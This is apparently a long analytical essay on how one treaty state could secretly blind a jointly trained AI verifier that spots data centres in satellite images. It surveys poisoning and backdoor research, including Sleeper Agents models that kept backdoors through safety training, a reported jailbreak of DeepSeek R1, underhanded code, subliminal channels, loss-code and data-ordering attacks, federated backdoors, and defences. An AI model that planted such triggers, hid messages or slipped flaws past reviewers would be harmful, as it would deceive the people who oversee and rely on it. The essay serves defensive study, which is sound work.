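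On GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth did raise the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success, from 20 to 90. That is four and a half times as many, whereas the simple verifier would need sixteen times as many. A and B set the learning rate together, so B could insist on a low one. The attack would then need more poisoned examples but would still be possible, and the model would also learn more slowly from honest examples.

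Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes. It says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex aims such as backdooring code, which earlier work found harder than triggering gibberish. The study also did not demonstrate an attack that survives the full process of turning a raw model into a product.

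A verifier's planted answer is simple too, since A needs only one wrong label. But recognising a roof pattern across many buildings, seasons and cameras is harder than recognising a fixed string of characters. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, and the detector experiments have not held the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the size of the training collection.

### Larger models and different clean data

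Souly and colleagues think model size may matter even though the number of poisoned examples needed was the same at every size. Their larger models also trained on more clean text, so if clean text dilutes the poison even slightly, something about larger models must offset this. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, had tested the effect of size more directly on 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and concluded that larger models are more susceptible.

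Earlier results are mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues describe previous work on three models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights. One attack aimed to make the models judge negative texts to be positive, and it succeeded about 40 per cent of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the other two. A second attack aimed to worsen the models' work in general, and the largest model resisted it better than the smaller ones. The first attack is closer to what A wants, which is a specific false reading that leaves the rest of the model's work intact.

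*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates the claim that clean data hardly matters. It finds that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect. In one set of 15 runs, the model Qwen3-8B trained on 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, which were sequences of numbers. The planted behaviour, replying in German, never appeared on control prompts. The effect depended on the kind of clean data. Mixing in general instructions and answers made the German replies less frequent, and they disappeared when the clean data contained only instructions and answers.

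That result suggests that the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples depends on the rest of the training data, but the set-up is too unusual to show that a varied collection protects a verifier. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which every training example has the same small chance of being poisoned. It derives different scaling laws for different regimes, which is another reason not to treat 250 as a universal threshold.

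### What later updates do to a backdoor

In the simple verifier, clean training would never remove a backdoor, because examples without strips don't change w. Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so clean training does weaken backdoors, though at widely varying speeds.

Gu and colleagues took an American sign network that misread almost every marked sign and retrained its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. It then correctly read about 75 per cent of unmarked Swedish signs and 62 per cent of marked ones. A network without the hidden trigger scored 73 and 70 per cent after the same retraining, so a small part of the damage had carried over. Ma and colleagues retrained one of their detectors for 100 passes over clean pictures while adding two new kinds of object. The detector missed the wearer of the blue shirt in 99 per cent of frames before retraining and 79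 per cent afterwards.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the poisoned examples first and the clean ones later, the backdoor almost never worked after 100,000 clean examples. A and B's next update would be that size, so if it were entirely clean, it might erase the backdoor A had planted in the previous one. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, though, the switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 further rounds of clean training. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three cases and declined to draw a rule from them.

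Training aimed at the planted behaviour was far more effective. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. The examples did not contain the trigger, but whoever chose them had to know that the backdoor involved German. B's nearest equivalent might be to add correctly labelled images of data centres that resemble ordinary industry, which it could do without knowing about the strips. It is an open question whether this would weaken a backdoor in an image model.

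The best-known evidence on the other side is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a Claude model to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, and both survived standard safety training. The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Hubinger's team planted them directly, late in the model's development, rather than slipping them into a large body of text.

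Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the original training text of models with up to 7 billion weights. The backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived later safety training, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. This may be because safety training mainly weakens the behaviours it trains against, and it includes many harmful requests but very little gibberish. If so, an update full of correctly labelled data centres would weaken A's backdoor somewhat, but only to the extent that the model treats striped and unstriped sites alike.

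A doesn't have to rely on the link persisting. It contributes to every update, so it can plant the same link again each time, though each attempt would risk discovery.

### The DeepSeek R1 report

All of this evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. Banerjee and Aarne report one case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. They say the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on these repositories, and the text let users get round the model's safety rules. If this is accurate, someone working alone, with no access to the company, planted a working trigger in a leading model.

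The evidence is thin because Banerjee and Aarne cite only one post, co-written by Pliny, who is also the person claiming the feat. Pliny is known for getting models to break their rules, and a phrase can do that even if it was never in the training data. Firm proof would require a record that DeepSeek trained on those files, or a comparison with a version of the model that was not trained on them. The case makes it plausible that planted text can reach a real model, but it should not count as a measured success.

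### What a count of 250 means for a treaty partner

If the story is true, Pliny's difficulty was getting the text into the training data at all. Anthropic argues that access is the main constraint for attackers in general, rather than the number of examples, because someone who could guarantee that one poisoned web page was included could simply make the page longer. A has that access by treaty.

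If A supplies half of the 100,000 examples, 250 planted ones would be one in every 200 that it sends. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that B would achieve little by enlarging the collection to dilute them. Capping A's contribution would not help much either, because even with a limit of 10 per cent of the data, A could send 10,000 examples, 40 times as many as it needs.

Needing so few false labels also helps A to deny intent. Suppose 1 per cent of its 50,000 labels, or 500, are honest mistakes. Another 250 false labels would raise the error rate to 1.5 per cent, which still looks like carelessness. But the planted examples all show the same strips on the roof, so anyone who compared the mislabelled examples might notice.

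A could avoid false labels by putting strips on real warehouses and labelling them truthfully, but the simple verifier would learn the trigger very slowly. The model already gives an obvious warehouse (e = −4) little chance of being a data centre, so there is almost no error to correct and w barely changes. Matching the effect of 50 false labels would take about 29,000 of these striped warehouses, or about 580 if the model gave the buildings even odds of being data centres (e = 0).

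*TransCAB* (2022) describes a related backdoor for object detectors, in which the annotations are correct and a T-shirt is the trigger. It notes that one kind of clean-label attack works only when the victim fine-tunes an existing model, which is how A and B would make most updates. If every label were correct, B could detect the attack only by noticing the roofs.

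## What can a contributed patch hide?

A can also blind the verifier by changing the program around the model. The Underhanded C Contest (2015), a programming competition that rewards code that looks harmless but secretly misbehaves, set almost exactly this problem. It ran that year with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works against weapons of mass destruction.

### A detector that accepts fake warheads

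Two imaginary states have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, and each wants to be sure the other is destroying real ones. Plutonium gives off gamma rays in a pattern of peaks that is very hard to reproduce with other materials, so an inspector could identify a real warhead by measuring its spectrum. But the spectrum would also reveal design secrets, so the states build a detector that compares each measurement with a reference pattern and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no".

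Entrants wrote the short function that makes the comparison. It had to work on ordinary inputs but return "yes" for a fake under conditions that the host country could arrange. Entries scored higher if the code was short and readable, and if the author could pass off the bug as an innocent mistake if someone found it. A wants the same deniability. Entrants had to assume that nobody had doctored the reference patterns, so the contest tested only what a state could hide in code.

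Scott Craver, who runs the contest, received more than 40 entries and described the best in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016). About a third of the entries used the same quirk of computer arithmetic. Dividing zero by zero produces a value that means "not a number", and any comparison with that value is false. If the code rejects a warhead whose score is below the threshold, a warhead with an undefined score passes. Few of these entries impressed the judges, partly because experienced programmers look out for unguarded divisions. One entrant anticipated this and included a check for undefined values, but a missing character kept it from working.

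Another entry had its flaw in the logging code. A log message of the right length overflowed into neighbouring memory and slightly changed a number that the comparison used. A reviewer short of time might well skip that code.

The winner was Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, who posted his 66 lines of code in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016). A computer can store a number in eight bytes or, less precisely, in four. One of Åkesson's files prepares the spectra as eight-byte numbers, but a function in another file reads them as four-byte numbers. The function therefore reads only the first half of each spectrum and shrinks the differences between its values, so that counts of 10 and 1,000 come out close together. The host could remove most of the plutonium and still get a match, as long as something else supplied radiation in the half the function ignores.

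Each file looks correct when read separately. Craver says that nothing in the program looks even slightly suspicious apart from the mismatch. The judges also liked that the host would not have to touch the computer, because an unusual test object was enough.

The contest proved that such code can exist, but not how often it would get past a hostile reviewer. The judges knew every entry had a flaw, and each entrant supplied a separate file explaining it. The published results give no detection rate. In its statement on the result, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative said there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms control verification. It added that inspectors could gain confidence in hardware by choosing units at random or taking them apart, but that there was no consensus on how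 to develop software both sides could trust.

### A hidden message in a missile counter

The contest's *FAQ* traces the problem to Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each message would carry a digital signature that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could also carry a secret message.

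Klaus Schmeh retells the story on ScienceBlogs (2018). Each silo would have contained a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. By choosing a suitable algorithm, the Soviet Union could have made the module reveal the missiles' location in messages that seemed to report only how many there were.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) explains the simplest version. Suppose each message has two encrypted forms that both decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever one the unit produces, finds the text it agreed to, and lets the message through. The receiver also notes which form arrived, and this choice conveys one extra bit. Ten bits could single out one silo in 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The earliest channels of this kind could carry only a couple of bits, but by 1998 Simmons could describe signatures that carried a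 couple of hundred.

The historical record is thin. The contest's FAQ says that the two countries jointly developed the system to implement part of the SALT II arms treaty, but Simmons's summary says only that the United States was considering it. Schmeh reports that one of his readers doubts the link with SALT II. He also writes that the National Security Agency thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice, and that the United States never used the system because it cost too much. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* confirms the general aim, which was to report the number of missiles but not their location.

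Simmons's channel leaked a secret but did not make anyone miss a violation. It is relevant to B because the host could confirm that every message was correct and still not know everything the module was doing.

### Preprocessing and thresholds

Before a thermal image reaches the model, preprocessing code crops it, corrects it for weather and adjusts its scale. Suppose A points out that warm rivers cause false alarms and contributes a correction that subtracts unusual heat from water. The correction could also erase the plume of warm water downstream of a river-cooled data centre. The model would then miss the plume even if it had learned to recognise such plumes perfectly, because the image it received would no longer contain one.

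One contest entry worked similarly. It divided the radiation counts by the length of the scan, which is a normal step. If the host tampered with the clock so that the scan seemed to end before it began, the result was negative and the fake passed. Inspection experts told the organisers they could not rule out such tampering, because the host may have physical custody of the machines.

A could propose that the parties upgrade to a version of a popular library in which it has found a useful flaw, rather than write the flawed code itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that common machine-learning tools, including those for preprocessing images, contain millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors. Attackers can already use flaws in these tools to fool image-recognition systems.

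Code that deletes the plume removes it from every image, however many correctly labelled examples B supplies, whereas false labels only shift the model's answers gradually. But B can read the code and run it on any image, including an image of one of the 40 river-cooled sites it already knows about.

A decision threshold is even easier to read, because it is a single number. A could propose raising it from 50 to 90 per cent for sites near water and cite real figures on false alarms. A river-cooled site with a score of 80 per cent would then go unreported. B's experts can see the whole patch and might accept it on its merits. B would have to check which violations each threshold would leave unreported, as well as how many false alarms it prevents.

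### The training objective

The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, such as the −ln p used earlier. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed that someone who can change only the code that computes the loss can plant a backdoor without seeing the training data or the finished model.

During training, their code makes copies of some of the images in memory, adds a trigger to the copies, and gives them the answer that the attacker wants. It then combines two penalties:

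loss = α₀ × (penalty on the real images) + α₁ × (penalty on the marked copies).

The attacker cannot know in advance which values of α₀ and α₁ will teach the model both tasks, so the code computes them during training.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. A model trained from scratch scored 65.3 per cent on ordinary images with or without the backdoor, and the trigger produced the planted answer 99 per cent of the time. They also planted a backdoor while fine-tuning an existing model, which more closely resembles A and B's updates. With a physical toy as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, and the backdoor again worked 99 per cent of the time.

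In another test, the code taught a model that judges film reviews to treat any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed, at 91.3 per cent compared with 91.4, and the planted rule worked 98 per cent of the time. Some reviewers mention Ed Wood anyway, so the attack did not need their cooperation. Blinding a verifier to river-cooled sites would work in the same way, although code can insert a name into a sentence far more easily than it can draw a convincing river-cooled data centre.

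An auditor who checked every image and label in A and B's collection would find nothing wrong, because the false examples exist only briefly while the program runs. The usual software tests would not help much either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular machine-learning code repositories checked the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the output) but not its value.

The attack leaves traces because its extra calculations make training take longer and use more memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov think this helps only a defender who knows the normal figures, and that most users don't. A and B would know these figures fairly well after a few updates of the same model on the same machines. The extra calculations also change the computational graph, a map of the operations that lead from the input to the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose that an expert approve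 and sign the correct graph, and that software compare every training step with it. The check assumes that the attacker has changed only the loss code and cannot tamper with the signed graph.

A would also find this kind of code hard to explain. Confusing two types of number could be an accident, but writing a function that draws metal strips on roofs and changes the labels could not. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that careful inspection can discover such code, and they wrote the paper partly to persuade developers to inspect more carefully.

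### The order of the examples

Training programs normally split the examples into small batches and go through them in random order. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) asked what an attacker could do by controlling only which genuine examples the model receives and when.

If the training steps are small, their total effect is nearly the same in any order. Order matters mainly through a correction proportional to the square of the learning rate, but over a long training run this can do serious damage. When the researchers rearranged examples between batches, one image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent, a drop B would notice at once.

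To plant a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues searched for groups of genuine images that would shift the model's weights in roughly the same way as images with a trigger and a false label. They fed these groups to the model in place of normal batches. A pattern that covered the whole picture then produced the planted answer in up to 91 per cent of cases when they had access to the model under attack, and 68 per cent when they had to work with a substitute. These rates varied a good deal with the planted answer, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 percentage points. Ordinary poisoned images achieved over 99 per cent.

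A's roof strips would probably be a much weaker trigger. When the researchers used nine white lines at the top of the picture, the attack succeeded at most 34 per cent of the time with access to the model and 18 per cent without it. Chance alone would give about 10 per cent.

Every image and label in this attack is genuine, so no check of the collection could expose it. The method also repeats some examples and omits others, although the paper describes the backdoor as a matter of data order. A log of the examples in each batch would show the repeats and omissions. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to prove where the randomness in their training came from. A and B could each submit a sealed random number, open both together, and use the sum to fix the order of the examples. Neither could then choose the order alone, and B could later check the log against that order.

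### Weight changes

A might refuse to hand over images of its own sites and propose federated learning instead. Each participant would train a copy of the model at home and send only the changes to the weights to a central server, which would average them.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that this makes planting a backdoor much easier. A single participant could, in one round, give the joint model a backdoor that worked 100 per cent of the time. In a next-word prediction system with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed to control only 8 of them to make the backdoor work half the time, compared with 400 for an attacker who could only poison the participants' data.

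A has this advantage because it controls its whole local training process and can edit the result. Suppose A wants to change the joint model by an amount d. Late in training, when honest participants send changes close to zero, averaging over n participants would shrink A's change to d/n, so A multiplies it by n before sending it. With thousands of participants, the multiplied change would be enormous, and the server could reject it for its size. With two, A only has to double it, so a limit on size is much less useful in a treaty between a few states.

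Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted backdoors that needed no artificial trigger, such as one that made a classifier mistake cars with a racing stripe for birds. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses image-editing software to add natural-looking features, such as black sunglasses, to the attacker's private training pictures. In a federated update, B would never see those pictures.

Researchers dispute whether a single large replacement would work outside the laboratory. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers it less realistic in practical systems than sending smaller malicious changes over several rounds. It adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as the other participants keep training the model. A and B's arrangement would favour A, because A contributes half the changes in every round.

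Many federated systems encrypt the individual changes so that the server can recover only their sum. This would conceal a dishonest contributor among a dozen signatories, but if there were only two, B could work out A's change by subtracting its own from the total. A's change would still be millions of numbers with no readable meaning, and theorists have proved that a dishonest trainer can, in some settings, hide a backdoor that no feasible test will find. B would therefore do better to refuse weight changes and accept only examples and code, from which the parties can train the model together. A would then have to reveal more about its sites or contribute less.

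### A contributor who earns trust first

Reviewers tend to check a colleague's work less carefully if it has always been good. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and found a hidden entry point in its two latest releases. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches to the project since 2021 and had become one of its maintainers before planting the code.

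Most of the hostile code was inside files that the project appeared to use only for testing. The script that activated it came with the packaged releases but was missing from the public source code, so someone who reviewed only that source code would not have seen how the attack worked. B should therefore build its own copy of the verifier from the exact code it has reviewed, and should treat any file that people can't read, including a file of test images, as a possible hiding place.

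A treaty partner doesn't need a false name, and B would distrust A from the start. But an agreement may last for decades, and A could send fifty honest patches before a dishonest one. If B's scrutiny depends on A's record, A can easily weaken that scrutiny by sending honest patches first.

### What reviewers can do

The parties could insist on small, readable patches. That would rule out most of the hiding places used in XZ Utils, but Åkesson needed only 66 lines to hide a flaw. That flaw also depended on how two files fit together, so B would have to read the whole program, not just the lines A changed. A stricter programming language would help. The contest's organisers say they chose C because so many things can go wrong at the hardware level.

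B's reviewers have good reason to be thorough, unlike volunteers on an open-source project. The Underhanded C Contest itself concludes that software needs more code review. Even so, A loses little when B finds a deniable bug. B can reject the patch, but it can hardly accuse A of cheating over a mismatched number type, and A can try again in the next update. B could treat every serious bug the same way, whatever its cause, for example by requiring A to pay for a fresh review of everything A has contributed.

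As a stronger check, B can write its own version of the preprocessing and decision code from a written description that both sides have agreed on. The parties then run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference. To hide a flaw from this check, A would have to plant the same flaw in B's version. The comparison can also continue on every real case, which a test before adoption cannot do. Åkesson's function might pass every test that B thought of, but the first fake warhead would produce a "yes" from one program and a "no" from the other.

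The comparison works less well for training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that results on graphics processors depend on the hardware and on randomness in the operating system, so two honest runs can produce different models. Those models will give different results for some borderline sites. And if the agreed description itself calls for subtracting heat from rivers, both versions will do so and their outputs will match.

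The parties could go further and write the description in mathematical form, then prove that the code meets it. Simmons's discovery led to work of this kind. In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt proposed a way to authenticate messages that provably leaves no room for a hidden message, and discussed its use in treaty verification. A proof that the comparison function uses every part of the spectrum at full precision would have ruled out Åkesson's flaw. But nobody can define as exactly what a data centre looks like in a thermal image, which is why A and B need a trained model. A proof could therefore cover the code around the model but not what the model has learned.

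AI systems can now do part of the reviewing. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and repaired 43. This is encouraging for B, but the competition concentrated on security holes that a program can confirm by triggering them, for example by causing a crash. Åkesson's code runs normally and gives a wrong answer, so a reviewer has to know the right answer to notice the fault. A can also run the same tools on its own patch and keep rewriting it until they find no flaws.

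## Do contributions from many sources protect the model?

B can check A's code by writing a second version and comparing the outputs. It can't check A's examples this way, because it doesn't know what A's buildings contain. If other states joined the agreement and seven states each supplied a seventh of the examples, the other six could contradict A. Reducing A's share does little to stop it from planting a hidden trigger, which seems to take a roughly fixed number of examples. But extra contributors let the parties compare contributions, and how far that protects the model depends on how they combine them.

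### One merged collection

The oldest result, from Kearns and Li (1993), is discouraging. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* considers an adversary who corrupts a fraction α of the training examples and knows both the learning method and the truth. It proves that no method can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α). If 10 per cent of the examples are corrupt, the best possible guarantee is an error rate of about 11 per cent. More data does not lower this limit, because the adversary corrupts the same fraction of it.

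Their proof describes two possible worlds that produce identical data. Suppose A sends 360 river-cooled sites labelled "ordinary industry", and the other contributors send 360 labelled "data centre". In one world these buildings are data centres and A is lying. In the other they are ordinary industry and the other contributors' labels are false. Once the parties merge the examples, the collection looks the same in both worlds. Any method will therefore treat river-cooled sites the same way in both, and be wrong in one of them.

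The formula gives the point at which A's false examples equal the honest examples from river-cooled sites in number. If those sites make up a share ε of the honest data, their honest examples make up ε(1 − α) of the whole collection. Setting α = ε(1 − α) gives ε = α/(1 − α). With 360 false labels among 100,000 examples, A can cancel out the honest labels on a group that makes up about 0.36 per cent of the honest data. Errors on a group that small would barely change the average error rate, but they may be enough for A's purposes.

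This is a worst case, in which the contested group happens to be just the right size for the adversary. Random mistakes do much less harm. Kearns and Li report earlier work showing that some kinds of rule can be learned even when random errors affect almost half the labels.

*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) draws a similar contrast for sources of varying quality, between a learner who knows where each item came from and one who doesn't. The second learner needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as much data as the first, where ε now measures how far the average source is from being uninformative. So for most sites, the parties could make up for lost source labels by collecting more examples. But A can make the average label on river-cooled sites worthless by matching every true label with a false one, and then no amount of extra data is enough.

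### Keeping the sources apart

The model is easier to protect if the parties record who sent each contribution. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that learning can succeed when fewer than half the sources are corrupt, even if the corrupt ones work together.

For each pair of contributors, their method finds the model whose error rates on the two contributors' examples differ most, and uses that difference as the distance between them. It keeps a contributor only if that contributor is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the examples from those it kept. Since most contributors are honest, anyone kept must be close to at least one honest contributor, so training on their examples can't mislead the model very much.

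Leaving out constants and logarithms, the resulting model's error exceeds the best achievable error by at most

1/√(km) + α/√m,

where k is the number of honest contributors, m is the number of examples from each, and α is now the fraction of contributors that are corrupt. The first term is the error to expect from pooling all the honest data. The second is the error to expect from a single contributor's data, multiplied by α, and it is the price of not knowing who is lying.

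A corrupt contributor can hide only within the chance differences between honest ones. Those differences shrink as each contributor sends more examples, but adding contributors does not make any two honest ones more alike. Suppose two of seven contributors are corrupt and all seven send 10,000 examples each. The formula gives 0.0045 + 0.0029, or about 0.0073. Recruiting 700 contributors, 200 of them corrupt, would provide a hundred times as much data and lower the total to 0.0033. If the original seven each sent a million examples instead, the total would fall to 0.0007. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that no method can rule out an error of α/(8m), however many contributors there are.

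They showed that the source labels are essential. If the parties merge their data first, the same corrupt contributors can cause an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 1 in 20, however much data they have.

For A and B the practical guarantee is weak. With the constants restored, the bound on error for seven contributors with 10,000 examples each is at least 13 percentage points above the best achievable error, at 95 per cent confidence. If river-cooled sites make up 0.4 per cent of all cases, the model could miss every one of them and stay well within that bound. Bringing the bound below 0.4 points would take more than 10 million examples from each contributor. The method might do much better in practice than its guarantee, but the theorem does not account for the computation the comparisons would take.

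### Two states that contradict each other

With only two contributors, one dishonest state makes up half of them, so the theorem no longer applies. Suppose A and B label the same river-cooled sites, A always as "ordinary industry" and B always as "data centre". The parties know who sent each label, but they can't tell which state is lying, because the labels would be the same whether A was hiding data centres or B was inventing them.

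A training method can use only the data it receives. Suppose it produces a model that answers "data centre" for these sites with probability q. The model is wrong with probability 1 − q if B is honest, and with probability q if A is. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the model is wrong at least half the time. No algorithm can avoid this, because the data doesn't show whether A or B is honest.

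Even if A has the obvious motive to lie, as B might argue, always believing the accuser would let B make the verifier flag innocent sites, perhaps to get inspectors into buildings it is curious about.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, accept that nobody can pick the right answer when half the data may be false, so they aim for a short list of answers that includes it. A and B could apply this by training a separate model on each state's examples and sending inspectors wherever the two models disagree. If A lies about a site that B has labelled correctly, the contradiction is easy to see, even though the data can't settle which label is right. A therefore does better to lie about sites that B has never labelled.

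### When only one state knows the answer

The theorem for many sources assumes that all honest contributors draw their data from the same distribution, but states don't. If A is the only state that builds river-cooled data centres, the other six may have no examples of them, which would leave the verifier with one source of data on this design instead of seven.

The pairwise comparison can't help here either. Suppose A and a third state, C, each send 10,000 examples, and the two sets are alike except that A's includes 360 river-cooled sites and C's includes none. If A labels its sites truthfully, a model that is wrong only about river-cooled sites has an error rate 3.6 points higher on A's data than on C's. If A lies, a model that is right about everything has the same gap. The distance between A and C is therefore the same whether or not A is honest. A strict limit on distance would exclude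 A even if it were honest, and the verifier would lose its best examples of the design, while a loose limit would admit A even if it lied.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what such differences cost in federated learning. Let d measure how quickly honest contributors' weight changes diverge as the model gets further from its best state. The corrupt fraction then has to stay below

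1/(2 + d²).

This limit is the familiar one half if d is 0, a third if d is 1, and a sixth if d is 2. A group of seven could therefore tolerate three, two or one corrupt members respectively.

Some error is unavoidable even below the limit. With f corrupt contributors out of n, it is at least proportional to f/(n − (2 + d²)f). For seven contributors and d = 1, this expression is 1/4 with one corrupt contributor and 2 with two, so the second makes the unavoidable error eight times as large. No guarantee is possible if honest contributors can differ without limit. The proof again sets up two situations that look identical but have different honest groups.

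A robust method can sometimes work even when contributors' data differ. In one experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave each of seven honest contributors a single, different data point and added three corrupt contributors. A robust method still learned to fit a simple linear relation. But every honest point carried some information about that relation, whereas data from C's air-cooled sites may reveal very little about A's river-cooled ones.

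The problem remains in more recent theory. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a dilemma in learning from sources that differ and may be corrupt. Pooling them too freely introduces bias, but learning from each one separately gives up the benefit of sharing. If the sharing method isn't robust, a few corrupt sources can ruin the whole result.

Differences between sources can increase the number of examples a model needs, even when everybody is honest. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies k sources with a limited rate of label errors. To get within ε of the best error, a learner needs a number of examples that grows as k/ε², unless it learns each source separately. For a single source, the number can grow as 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples per source instead of 100.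 The parties might therefore prefer a separate model for each country or design, but the model for river-cooled sites would then depend almost entirely on A.

### A few cases that everybody trusts

One defense is to use information that no contributor could have tampered with. Charikar and colleagues consider a learner with a large untrusted collection and a small set of verified examples. The learner uses the large collection to narrow the possibilities to a short list, then uses the verified examples to choose one. They estimate informally that the number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

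This can work even if most of the data is false. Planted data either resembles the honest data, in which case it can't shift the result far, or looks very different and forms a separate cluster. For estimating an average, the possible error grows roughly as one over the square root of the honest share, so it about doubles if only a quarter of the data is honest. An adversary can create several plausible clusters, but the verified examples show which one contains the honest data.

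For A and B, the list has two entries that differ only on river-cooled sites. A verified sample without river-cooled sites would not help inspectors choose between them. But if inspectors can establish what is inside one disputed building, that is strong evidence about which state's labels to believe. A could still have labelled a few sites truthfully in case they were checked, so the inspectors, not A, should pick the building.

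The proofs cover simpler models than an image classifier. Charikar and colleagues proved their results for problems in which the penalty has a single valley, while the penalty of a deep network has many. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2021) proved that learning is possible when most labellers are adversaries and the learner has limited access to a trusted one, but only for rules that answer yes once some quantity passes a threshold. They also found that asking labellers to compare two cases could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. People may find it easier to agree on which of two sites uses more power than on what either site is for.

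### Letting separate models vote

Another approach limits how much of the system each contributor can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and chooses the answer with the most votes. An example added to one part can change only one vote. If the winning answer leads by g votes, an attacker has to change more than g/2 votes to overturn it, ignoring ties.

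The parties could train a separate model on each contributor's examples and have the models vote. Suppose seven models vote 5 to 2 that a site is a data centre. One dishonest contributor can change the vote to 4 to 3, which leaves the verdict the same, but two can change it to 3 to 4, which reverses the verdict. A unanimous verdict can withstand three dishonest contributors, a 6 to 1 verdict can withstand two, and a 4 to 3 verdict can withstand none. The parties don't need to know who is dishonest or how the attack works.

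Levine and Feizi assigned each example to a part by a fixed calculation on its contents, not by contributor. Their guarantee therefore covers a number of individual changed examples, which can never be more than half the number of models. To withstand 250 planted examples, A and B would need at least 500 models, each trained on about 200 of their 100,000 examples. If they divided the data by contributor, all 250 would end up in A's part and affect only one vote.

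Smaller parts also make worse models. On the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a vote of 50 models was right 70 per cent of the time, and half the test pictures were safe from at least nine added or removed examples. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56 per cent and the guarantee for half the pictures fell to five examples, because the weaker models' votes were often close. The same happened with German road signs, where accuracy fell from 89 to 56 per cent when the number of models rose from 50 to 100.

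The figures are much better if only the labels can be false. All the models can then learn general visual features from all the pictures, while each learns from the labels only in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89 per cent accuracy, and 392 false labels could not have changed the result for half the test pictures. A and B could get trustworthy images from jointly controlled satellites. But if the parties spread 400 river-cooled sites over 1,000 parts, at least 600 models would have no labelled example of the design, so the vote on such a site might be close even if every label were true.

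*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this weakness is unavoidable. It conjectures that if a model needs n honest examples to answer accurately, a collection of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. Suppose a model must see 40 river-cooled sites to learn the design, and such sites make up 0.4 per cent of all examples. The model then needs 10,000 examples, so a collection of 100,000 could tolerate about ten poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. If the conjecture is right, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees of voting by using each example in several models.

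Voting can also fail less often than its guarantee suggests. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that makes a small language model bring up a chosen subject. The attackers manipulated 10 per cent of the examples used to teach the model which answers people prefer. When the subject was Donald Trump, the attack succeeded in 35.7 per cent of cases against a single model and 1.5 per cent when 20 models voted on each word. One possible reason is that each of the 20 models received only a fraction of the poisoned examples, too few to teach it the behaviour.

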